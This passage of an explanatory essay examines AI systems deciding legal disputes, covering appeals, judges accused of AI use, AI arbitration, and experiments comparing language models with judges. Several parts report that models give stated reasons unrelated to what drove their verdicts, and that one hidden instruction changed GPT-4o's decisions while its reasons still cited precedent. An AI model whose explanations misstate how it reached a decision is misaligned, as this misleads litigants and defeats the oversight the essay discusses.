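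Some appeals from government agencies go further and let the parties bring new evidence. In *WCF Hardware Distributors (Pty) Ltd v CSARS* (2026), a case about customs duty on imported hinge parts, the High Court of South Africa described this kind of appeal as a complete rehearing, with or without additional evidence, in which the court takes the place of the customs commissioner. Such an appeal would suit AI verdicts that were wrong because the file was incomplete.

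### Results, reasons and whole systems

These calculations assume that the reviewer decides the case and compares the result with the AI's. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the AI to do this, but it takes as long as deciding the case without AI. On a judgment call, there may also be no single right result to compare with.

Checking the stated reasons is quicker. The reviewer can confirm that the lease contains the clause the draft relies on, that the cited case exists, and that the conclusion follows. These checks test whether the verdict is justified but not what caused it, because a language model can give sound reasons that had little to do with its answer. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models of that time sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations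 almost never mentioned the pattern.

An AI's refusal letter could cite a missing payslip when the claimant's address had tipped the decision. Human judges can also reach a conclusion first and find the reasons afterwards, but with an AI, a reviewer can change the address, leave everything else in the file alone, and run the system again. If the decision changes repeatedly, the address matters, even if it isn't in the letter. This test is impossible with a judge, who can't forget the original file. Someone who suspects discrimination would therefore gain a lot from a reviewer who has access to the system as well as to its stated reasons.

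Running the same experiment on thousands of files amounts to a review of the system itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending all appeals about a given system to one specialised team, much as the United States sends patent appeals to a single court whose judges tend to know more science. The team could develop general principles for the system's developers to follow, as lower courts follow precedent. If many hospitals used the same system, an outside body similar to an auditor could hear all their appeals.

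A specialised team would see more patterns than reviewers working separately, but it would also need a random sample of all disputes, because appeals alone would overstate how often the AI is wrong. In the example, it is wrong in 40% of appeals but only 8% of all disputes. Unlike a reviewer handling a single file, a team that found a serious fault might have to choose between suspending the system, which would leave thousands of people waiting, and letting it keep issuing verdicts the team no longer trusted.

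### Judges who may have used AI

Three rulings from 2026 show how differently courts respond to allegations that AI influenced a human judge. Each complaint was that a judge had handed some of the work to AI, and none of the cases involved an official AI verdict.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting (temporary) judge ordered that they stay at the private school, and later ruled that this order would apply while the father sought a further appeal. Lawyers for both sides accepted that 11 references in the later judgment were wrong. Some attributed passages to cases that didn't contain them, and one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", didn't exist and hadn't been supplied by either side's lawyers.

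On 31 July, three judges in Johannesburg dismissed the father's appeal. Wright and Mahosi considered the order correct and found it unnecessary to discuss AI. The third judge, Opperman, agreed with the outcome but wrote separately. She called AI the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, though she did not find that the acting judge had used it. Because the father was entitled to a decision under law that exists, she decided the matter afresh and reached the same order. She also held that the errors were serious enough for a professional body to investigate.

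Opperman wrote that if the true decision-maker had been a machine, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, considers her judgment the leading discussion of the subject in the common-law world. But her remark about machines carries limited legal weight because the other two judges didn't join it and her own decision didn't depend on it.

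Four weeks earlier, in a ruling that Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court had taken a much stricter line. It held that a decision resting on precedents invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they had no effect on the result, and sent the case back for a new one. That rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations and spares the losing party from proving that a fake case changed the outcome. But it can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. In the Johannesburg case, it would have cancelled an order that all three judges thought was right and left two children unsure, in the middle of the school year, where they would be going. Fresh review by the appeal court gave the father a decision under real law without the delay of sending the case back.

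An Italian judge in Oristano, Sardinia, ruled against a company in a civil case, and the judgment included text pasted from a chatbot. Niezalezna.pl's *Sędzia korzystał z AI* (2026), relaying a report from the Italian newspaper Il Messaggero, says the chatbot had offered to write a paragraph in the style of a judgment. The company's lawyers appealed, and the appeal court in Cagliari accepted that the text showed an exchange with a chatbot. But it held that this alone did not prove that the judge had handed over the interpretation of the law, the assessment of the evidence or the final decision. L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* (2026) describes the upheld judgment as partly written with AI.

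The pasted text gives the appeal court some support. The chatbot said its paragraph would follow the approach the judge wanted to take, which suggests the judge had already chosen one. But the company had to argue from a fragment of the conversation that it received by accident. If the person who lost must prove that the judge delegated the decision, and only the judge has the rest, few such appeals can succeed.

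In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the plaintiff sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had relied on AI to write rulings in a family case. On 12 August, the US District Court for the District of Nevada permanently dismissed the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that people can't sue judges for their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones, and that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial act. The court therefore held that the judge would be immune even if the allegation were true. Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that nothing in the decision supports the claim that the judge used AI at all.

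Immunity blocks a lawsuit against a judge who delegates a decision, but it doesn't make the delegation lawful, and an appeal in the state courts and a disciplinary complaint remain possible. Appeal courts decide afresh whether immunity applies. The Ninth Circuit (2026), which hears federal appeals from Nevada, reviewed another such dismissal *de novo* in June and upheld it.

An ordinary appeal is therefore the main way for someone in the plaintiff's position to change the result, but the usual standards of review could protect an AI's work from reversal. In *Anderson*, the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings count as the judge's own and that appeal courts may reverse them only for clear error. By the same logic, appeal courts would give facts that an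 AI found and a judge signed the deference due to someone who watched the witnesses, even if the judge had barely thought about them.

One remedy would be to apply clear-error review only when the judge has weighed the evidence. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has already applied a similar test to arbitration, asking whether an arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. A trainee named Milo had written the first draft of the award, following the arbitrator's views and directions, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. The court upheld the award, partly because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work.

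A court can ask a judge and a human assistant what happened between them, but if the judge used a chatbot, the best evidence is the conversation log, which would show whether the judge supplied a conclusion or asked for one. If courts required judges to keep these logs and let appeal judges read them in private, a losing party wouldn't have to depend on the judge having carelessly pasted chatbot text into the ruling. Judges might object that their private notes have always been confidential, and some would probably switch to tools that leave no record.

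Italy's highest court may soon have to address the issue. The company from Sardinia has taken its case there. In a separate dispute from Catania, the parties asked the court to have its full bench consider the use of AI in drafting judgments. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* reports that the court adjourned the Catania case on 28 October for procedural reasons, without deciding whether judges may use AI this way.

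## Decisions in which AI has the final word

Under *AI final say*, no human can change the AI verdict on its merits, whatever the standard of review. A legal system could adopt this arrangement by statute, by the parties' consent, or by using a machine to decide challenges to human decisions. So far, statutes on automated decisions have generally allowed people to challenge those decisions in court, and no court is publicly known to have enforced an award that an AI made alone. The best-known machine system for deciding challenges to human decisions is used in baseball.

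### Automated decisions under German law

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a fee notice, entirely automatically. Another legal provision must permit automation for that kind of decision, and the law must leave the authority no discretion or room for judgment. A program could therefore calculate a fee from a tariff, but it couldn't choose which of several orders to make against a noisy bar. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the program would have missed. German tax law has a similar scheme, in which a taxpayer can prompt an official to look at a return by writing in a field for extra information.

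The recipient of one of these decisions can usually object within a month or go to an administrative court, which investigates the facts itself. German courts defer to authorities mainly where the law gives those authorities a choice. Section 35a excludes such cases, so the decisions it allows to be automated are those that courts review most fully. Germany's constitution also guarantees access to a court for anyone whose rights a public authority violates. A challenge therefore sends the case to human review, and the automated decision becomes final only if nobody challenges it.

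Other legislatures could go further and bar courts from reviewing automated decisions, which would give AI the final say if the agency offered no human appeal of its own. Until 1988, US law had a similar bar on court review of most decisions on veterans' benefits.

### Private arbitration by AI

Private parties in the United States can come closer to finality, because arbitration law already lets most of a human arbitrator's mistakes stand. To enforce an award, the winner first asks a court to confirm it. In a petition published by Transnational Dispute Management, HBTPower asked a federal court to confirm an award of 13 April 2026 against Mohawk Energy, arguing that courts presume an award should be confirmed unless one of four statutory exceptions applies.

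Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to set aside an arbitration award if someone obtained it by corruption or fraud, if the arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt, if the arbitrator's misconduct (such as refusing to hear important evidence) harmed a party's rights, or if the arbitrator exceeded their powers. Section 10 does not list ordinary mistakes of fact or law.

In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties can't add by contract to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award. Mattel and its landlord had agreed that a court could overturn their award if the arbitrator's legal conclusions were wrong. Two companies that chose an AI arbitrator therefore couldn't use the Act to have a federal judge check the AI's reading of the law, even if both wanted that. They could still agree to a second arbitration before a human,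 and some states' laws allow wider review.

Arbitrus, from the startup Fortuna Arbitration, is meant to decide disputes without a human. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) gave its launch date as 3 February 2025 and its claimed price as a tenth of the usual cost. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) claims a reduction from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall and McLaren are founders of the company. A footnote in the paper suggests a smaller saving for disputes worth less than $75,000. It estimates that an efficient human arbitrator would spend 21 hours on such a dispute and charge $10,500, and says Arbitrus could do the work for half that.

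The paper also reports that, in a test on 100 hypothetical disputes, Arbitrus invented no sources, left no response incomplete, and relied on only two sources that the graders considered ungrounded. Those results are weak evidence that the right side won, since an opinion can cite real cases and still misjudge the contract. In the Law360 interview *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders claimed that Arbitrus would decide far more cases accurately than human arbitrators, but they spoke of its rulings as still to come.

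AI-only awards may exist even though there is no known court order enforcing one, because arbitration is mostly private and a loser who pays voluntarily gives the winner no reason to go to court. Evans (2026) argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* that courts cannot enforce these awards under the Act as written. The Act's wording does seem to imply that arbitrators are people, since it refers to arbitrators who are "guilty of misconduct". Gandall and colleagues point instead to a provision that requires courts to follow whatever method of appointing an arbitrator the parties have agreed on. Evans proposes that Congress amend the Act to cover matters such as informed consent and meaningful judicial review, which could make AI awards easier to enforce but also less final.

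The cases that have reached the courts involve human arbitrators accused of relying on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the claimant asked a US court to set aside an award that AI had allegedly helped to draft. Pashaeva's *AI and Exceeding Power* (2025) describes the case as one of the first of its kind. In the Canadian case mentioned earlier, the court annulled an award that appeared to be AI-drafted and cited only fictitious legal authorities. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court did so because the arbitrator had not followed the required procedure. It rejected the argument that the award violated public policy, because an error of law isn't a ground for annulment.

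Complaints like these depend on the parties having been promised a human arbitrator. If they had agreed to an AI arbitrator, they could hardly object that an AI decided the case, and a court might treat an invented precedent as an ordinary error of law. Consent could therefore remove the best argument yet used against AI-written awards.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in *AI in Arbitration*, a speech given on 4 June, that companies should be free to choose a machine's decision because they can already choose the law and the forum for their disputes (Vos, 2026). He sees courts as different because replacing their judges would take legislation, and Parliament would have to consider whether to keep a final appeal to a human in every case.

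Vos gave the example of eBay, which resolves disputes for about 60 million people a year within 24 hours, probably without humans. The comparison is imperfect because an eBay decision is not an arbitral award, and a dissatisfied user can usually still sue the other side. Vos also expected AI arbitration to go wrong at times, and thought a party could theoretically challenge an award in England if it was obtained in a way that was contrary to public policy. English law also allows an appeal on a point of law, unless the parties exclude it, as many standard arbitration rules do. Parties in England could therefore keep human review of an AI arbitrator's legal rulings, which parties relying on the US Act cannot do under *Hall Street*.

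Vos was speaking about commercial parties, who can negotiate. Gandall and colleagues expect automated arbitration to take over much of what public courts now do. Many American consumers and employees already accept arbitration through standard terms they haven't read, and a company could require an AI arbitrator by adding one sentence to those terms.

### A machine that hears the appeals

In Major League Baseball, a human umpire calls the pitch and a machine settles any challenge. Hasday's *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (2025), written before the league adopted this system, puts umpires' error rate on balls and strikes at about 8%. Even opponents of robot umpires accept that the machine is more accurate, so nobody has much reason to want a human to review its calls.

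Most of the umpires' errors still stand. In the 2025 trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches. If about half of those challenges succeeded and umpires erred on 8% of calls, challenges corrected roughly one error in six. This is an estimate, because the error rate comes from earlier seasons and the machine's strike zone differs from the one in the rule book.

Baseball's official rule describes a three-dimensional strike zone whose height depends on the batter's stance. Hasday notes that umpires usually call a ball when a pitch only clips the bottom of the zone's front edge, although the rule arguably makes it a strike, and that players and fans expect that call. The league had to choose a definition that a camera could apply. A legislature would have to do the same before a machine could have the last word on, say, whether a landlord gave "reasonable notice". It might replace the phrase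 with "14 days". But a human official could apply that rule too, so much of the machine's advantage would disappear once the rule was clear enough for the machine.

Appeals to a program could still be useful for calculations. For example, a claimant who thinks an official has miscounted their years of pension contributions could ask a program to recount them.

Appeals about disputed facts are a worse fit. The cameras track the pitch itself, but a machine deciding a legal appeal would have only the file, which would lack the employer's letter if the official never obtained it. A legal appeal may also settle what a rule means for later cases, whereas a ruling on one pitch doesn't affect the next.

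### The case for finality

American civil procedure usually puts accuracy first and sacrifices it only when a small gain in accuracy would cost too much. Hasday argues that people debating robot judges have reversed this priority by asking whether a machine is accurate enough that a human judge isn't worth paying for. If a machine were shown to be more accurate than human judges, there would largely be no need to choose between accuracy and efficiency.

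Hasday suggests three ways to show this. Everyone concerned might agree, as in baseball. Researchers might compare humans and machines on a measure such as how many released defendants offend, or on how well each matches the decisions of appeal judges. The third way is to use the Condorcet jury theorem to show that the machine's method is more reliable. According to the theorem, if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel is more likely to be right than a single judge. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% on a panel of nine. A machine that reliably reproduced the majority's answer would therefore be more accurate than a single judge. But if each judge is more often wrong than right, the majority of a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong.

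If an AI were more accurate than human judges, that would justify letting it decide cases first, but wouldn't by itself justify making its decisions final. In the earlier example, the AI was more accurate overall, but fresh human review of 1,000 appeals still produced 250 more correct outcomes because wronged people were more likely to appeal.

Cost is a better argument for finality. If each of those 1,000 hearings cost €300, the 250 additional correct outcomes would cost €1,200 each. That is hard to justify for a €50 parking penalty but easy for a disability pension worth €20,000. But if people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal, finality would be better even for the pension.

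Finality also saves time. Vos expects some companies to prefer an immediate, much cheaper machine decision to a human one that takes months or years. An appeal would bring back much of that delay, including for the party who deserved to win. But Vos also warns that people take days or months to accept an unwelcome outcome, however quickly a machine reaches it.

The most ambitious claim for giving AI the final word is that its decisions would be consistent. Kieffaber, who co-wrote the Arbitrus paper, has imagined a system called Judge.ai, which people could ask whether a planned action was legal under a statute and receive the same answer that it would later give in court. Nobody could rely on that answer if a human judge might reverse it on appeal. Arbitrus doesn't offer advance answers. Gandall and colleagues explain that US law forbids arbitrators from being partial, and that it is unsettled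 whether advising one side in advance would break that rule.

### Experiments with AI as the judge

The argument for finality assumes that AI can judge competently. Posner and Saran (2026) tested this in *Judge AI* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The appeal was by a military officer convicted of helping others commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the legal question was whether the officer's aid had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

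The experiment had four versions. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. They gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long. The approximate results below are derived from the differences they report.

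| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o | Law students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported upholding it | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent supported reversing it | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did and wasn't significantly affected by sympathy. The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. But GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent suggested reversing, and was less influenced by the precedent than the students were. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding decisions, perhaps because most appeals fail.

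They also repeated the test with other models and settings. In 12 of 14 reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was influenced by both.

War crimes appeals are rare, and the precedent in that case was not binding. *Silicon Formalism*, by the same researchers, used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Under Nebraska law she could recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

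In a Wyoming court, a firm rule required judges to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard was looser and favoured whichever state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people had lived. The designers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic. Each of the 61 federal judges had 50 minutes.

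GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges applied the damages cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They avoided it more under the South Dakota standard than under the Wyoming rule. When the standard called for the cap and the injured passenger was the sympathetic party, about 18% of the judges applied it. A machine that followed the majority of those judges, as in Hasday's use of the jury theorem, would have given the wrong answer.

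The results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Developers have since released newer models, so the table probably understates what AI can now do on such a question. But the experiment covered only one question and gave the models the facts and all the relevant law. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) proposes the harder test of whether models share people's sense of what is reasonable. Many disputes depend on that judgment, which no statute supplies.

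### Is a formalist a good judge?

In legal scholarship, a formalist is a judge who applies the rules regardless of the consequences, and a realist is one who also considers justice and policy. GPT-5 behaved like a formalist. People disagree about whether that makes it a better judge, and Posner and Saran have doubts. They point out that GPT-4o decided like law students, whom few people would choose over experienced judges, and conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the experienced ones.

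Experience might teach judges when a rule would cause injustice, but it might also teach them to favour people they like, so that argument isn't decisive. The judges in the war crimes case seem to have been swayed by remorse that had little or no bearing on guilt. A defendant who lacked the social skill to show remorse would have reason to prefer being judged by the students.

The realists' argument is stronger in the car accident case. *Silicon Formalism* suggests that some judges avoided the cap because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. The South Dakota standard was also flexible enough that some of their decisions may not have been errors, which would make the gap between the judges and GPT-5 smaller than it looks. In 2019, after the experiment, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the real cap as unconstitutional.

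The Kansas court changed the law openly and for everyone, whereas a judge who quietly picks the other state's law helps only one claimant and leaves the rule in place. A formalist could approve of the Kansas ruling and still object to the quiet evasion. But only a court with the power to reject a rule can openly change the law this way. If a formalist AI had the final word on damages, it would keep applying the cap correctly, and no case would reach the judges who could abolish it.

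### The influence of better arguments

In June 2026, news outlets including Scottish Legal News, in *Study*, reported that skilled advocates could sway AI judges. The reports drew on research by Suttle and Lillis (2026). *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either side. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote arguments for both parties, and twenty set-ups of various models then acted as the judge.

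Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, it should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of cases)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

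Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases, with the highest figure for DeepSeek's chat model. The larger commercial models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) were among the less persuadable, and the stronger advocate won roughly 60–63% of the cases they judged.

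A low persuadability score isn't always good, because a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one also scores close to 0. Suttle and Lillis checked for this by swapping the order of the parties and their arguments. The swap changed the winner in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had by then replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and in 14–17% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting had looked like one of the least persuadable judges, but the swap changed the winner in 58% of its cases.

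GPT-5's 200 correct answers are compatible with GPT-5.1's sensitivity to order. The car accident case had an answer that the experiment's designers considered correct, while the split appeals were chosen because they had no such answer. AI can therefore be very consistent on settled law and noticeably less consistent on open questions, where a final ruling is also hardest to defend as correct.

The researchers didn't give human judges the same pairs of arguments, so the results can't show whether AI is more easily swayed than people. Good lawyers presumably influence human judges too, and to some extent they should, since a better argument may contain a point the judge would have missed. When Suttle and Lillis gave advocates the arguments from the real case, those advocates won slightly more often, which suggests that legal content had some influence. But as they warned in Scottish Legal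 News, a persuadable AI judge would favour whoever could afford the better lawyer or the better AI.

One test shows why asking the same AI to reconsider is a poor substitute for an appeal. Researchers gave each model an argument against its earlier conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, reversed its conclusion in 55% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 11% when it could not. GPT-5.1 rarely reversed its conclusion, and did so less often when it could see its earlier answer. A losing party's chance on reconsideration could therefore depend more on the model and how the request is laid out than on the argument.

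### What finality removes

In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, 800 people wrongly lost, and if the AI's decision were final, none of them could get it corrected. Some of those errors would be isolated, such as a misread date on one payslip. A second AI from another developer might catch some of them cheaply, but it would miss any that both systems make, and the verdict would still depend on AI alone.

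Finality also removes one way of detecting recurring errors. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car accident experiment because it followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule. It seems to have treated the place where both people lived as decisive, whatever the law said. A final arbitrator with that fault would decide every such Wyoming case wrongly, yet its rulings would look consistent. Appeals would probably expose the fault quickly, because every losing party's lawyer could cite the same rule. Random audits could also find it, but if the verdicts were final, an audit could protect only future parties.

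The greatest loss when AI has the final word may be the check on whoever controls the model. In one of their follow-up tests, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It didn't become more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions, although 89% of its written reasons still mentioned precedent. A party reading those reasons would have had little chance of noticing that one added instruction had changed how the model decided.

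An arbitration company could make such a change by accident, or to please the businesses that name it in their contracts. Human arbitrators have a similar incentive to please repeat customers, but a company that runs an AI arbitrator could bias thousands of cases with a single edit. US law lets a court set aside an award for evident partiality, but to prove it, a losing consumer would need to see the instructions and compare many awards. The consumer might also be unable to rerun the case because the developer had withdrawn the model, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments. A law that made AI awards final could require companies to preserve the model and its instructions for as long as anyone could challenge the award, and to give an independent inspector access to both.

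## Whether people are owed a human judge

Suppose AI verdicts become more accurate than judges' decisions, and independent inspectors can examine the model and its instructions whenever they like. Many practical objections to giving AI the final word would then disappear, but some people would still object on principle. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI should never replace human judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. The arguments for this view start from different premises and don't all support the same right.

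### A last chance to assert one's rights

A government can use AI to set someone's pension and still let them challenge the result in court, but a final court decision cannot be appealed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech given in Edinburgh on 30 April, Vos (2026) called such a decision a person's "last chance" to assert their rights. On this view, people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after careful public debate and new legislation.

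A final decision doesn't obviously call for a human judge, though. Someone with one chance left should want the decision-maker least likely to get it wrong, and we are assuming that is the AI. Vos's account of the rule of law suggests a reply. He thinks the rule of law is meant to protect private citizens against abuse of power by the state. If a ministry buys the AI and can replace it after losing too many cases, a citizen who sues the ministry has no independent judge.

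But governments also appoint and pay human judges, who stay independent because ministers can't easily sack them or cut their pay. A legislature could try to protect a machine similarly, by giving an independent body control of the model. The premise therefore supports a human judge only as long as a machine's independence is harder to guarantee than a person's. It probably is harder, since one edit to a model can change every case, while replacing a whole bench takes years.

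Meaningful informed consent may be difficult to obtain. Vos expects parties to use machines by agreement at first, and acceptance to become automatic once they see how much faster and cheaper the machines are. A year earlier, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) suggested that injured people might rather have an AI set their damages than wait two years for a judge to reach much the same figure. An injured person who can't work may accept the machine only because they can't afford to wait.

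In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights considered similar pressure on the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, who had to accept arbitration or give up her professional career. The court held that she had not accepted it freely, so the arbitration had to offer the guarantees of a fair hearing. A claimant who can have a machine's decision this week or a judge's in two years has more choice than Pechstein had, but not much more if they need the money soon.

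Meliniotis (2026) argues in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* that English courts should enforce a settlement that two parties sign after reading an AI's view of their dispute, but not an advance promise to obey whatever the AI produces. People who agree afterwards know exactly what they are accepting. But the loser has the least reason to sign and could always refuse, so the AI would settle far fewer disputes.

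### Who should make the choice

In *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs (2026), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks the public should decide whether machines replace judges, rather than judges themselves. He calls this a "democratic question", particularly for taxpayers. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if they stood to lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or faced financial ruin.

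A vote is an odd way to settle what a court owes an individual, because few voters expect to fight a deportation or a custody case. Taxpayers may refuse to pay for a safeguard they don't expect to need, but that wouldn't show that the person in court has no claim to it. Yet judges who rule on whether society needs judges have an obvious interest in the answer. A legislature could make the choice within limits set by constitutional rights, which is how most countries already decide who gets a jury or a free lawyer. Canada's Federal Court has accepted part of Briggs's point. It told Canadian Lawyer, for the survey *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, that it would not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public.

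Nobody knows which decisions the public would let machines make. Briggs bases his guess on discussions he had about ten years ago, while reviewing the civil courts. Vos remembers a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras. He also used to say that people would never let machines make emotional decisions about their lives, but has since called that statement perhaps too unequivocal. He now accepts that some parents might prefer a machine to decide a custody dispute because it would take the emotion out. If many people feel that way, public acceptance won't depend only on how much is at stake.

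A monetary threshold would also be unfair to poorer people, because losing £300 is a nuisance to one household and a month's food to another. If a machine decided all claims below some figure, it would decide disputes that mattered a great deal to them.

### A judge who could stand in the litigant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) set accuracy aside because they expected arguments based on machine error to weaken as the technology improved. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be subject to judgment. A juror who convicts someone of theft today could face a theft charge next year, under the same law and before a similar jury. In their view, the verdict is an act of self-government among equals because juror and defendant could swap places.

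Brennan-Marquez and Henderson joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. An AI judge couldn't go to prison or lose custody of a child, as the people it judges could.

Many human judges can't realistically swap places with the people before them either. A judge on a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and a judge who is a citizen can't be deported. One could reply that the principle requires only that judges live under the same laws as everyone else, as they do under criminal law and most family law. That reply is weaker in immigration cases, where the person may badly want a human to listen. The principle fits juries best, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main example. It gives the least reason to require a human judge in cases such as an invoice dispute between two companies.

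A judge's ability to identify with a litigant can also lead to unfairness. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and a judge may find it easiest to sympathise with people who resemble them. Defenders of role reversal can answer that their principle concerns who has the standing to judge, whether or not the judge feels any sympathy. But they then have to accept more errors when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right in 92% of cases and a human in 85%, as in the earlier example, insisting on the human produces 70 more wrong outcomes in every 1,000 cases. The people wrongly decided against might not think that equality of standing justified those errors.

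### Responsibility for the decision

Meliniotis argues that judging is a practice of responsible human judgment, which a machine's output can't replace, however good. The argument draws on several philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, who held that a judge in a hard case must offer the interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light. An AI can produce such an interpretation, but in Meliniotis's view it doesn't believe the reasons it gives.

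Meliniotis sets two conditions that a decision must meet before the state enforces it. A human must be able to own the decision and answer for it, and the courts must be able to supervise the process. Wisdom and empathy make a better judge, but they aren't among these conditions, so the argument doesn't depend on showing that humans judge well.

Meliniotis argues that people are owed a human judge even if a machine would write the same ruling, because enforcement involves state force and the loser is entitled to have a person responsible for it. When bailiffs take someone's car, for example, the owner can name the judge who decided they should take it.

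A sceptic might say that "answering for" a decision means very little in practice. People generally can't sue judges for their rulings, and English law even allows parties to agree that an arbitrator need not give reasons. Meliniotis replies that judges are immune from damages but still responsible for their decisions, since they put their names and professional standing behind them. He adds that human biases vary between judges, and a party can challenge a particular judge, whereas a model repeats one set of biases everywhere. The point about bias is good, but it concerns consequences rather than principle, and courts could reduce the problem by using several different models. The argument of principle therefore rests largely on the judge's signature, and judges can sign AI drafts they have barely read.

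Meliniotis recognises this danger and considers a mixture of human and AI work a greater threat than full automation. If an AI summarises the case, identifies the issues and drafts the reasons, the judge becomes an editor or "mere publisher" of someone else's work. Meliniotis would therefore keep AI out of these tasks and let it correct typing errors or, at most, help judges express a conclusion they had already reached. Briggs has similar concerns, asking whether the public would really be getting a human judge if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft, and whether judges who worked that way would keep their skills.

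If Meliniotis is right, human review of every verdict doesn't satisfy the right to a human judge when the reviewer merely approves the AI's draft, even though many institutions present such review as the way to keep humans in charge. Sending a verdict to a human when someone contests it might satisfy the right better for the people who object, provided that the reviewer decides the case afresh.

Courts have usually been more tolerant of borrowed text. In a case where a trial judge had copied much of a judgment from one side's written arguments, the Supreme Court of Canada held that such a judgment stands unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not independently decided the issues. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too strong, because a judge could decide the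 case alone and use AI only for the wording. But according to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the judge in the Quebec arbitration case mentioned earlier held that an arbitrator can't hand over the decision itself to a third party, much less a language model.

### Developing the law

Vos also argues that humans must keep developing legal principles as society changes. Many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, and he says experiments have shown that machines can write equally compelling reasons for either side. He fears that the law would stagnate if machines made all the decisions.

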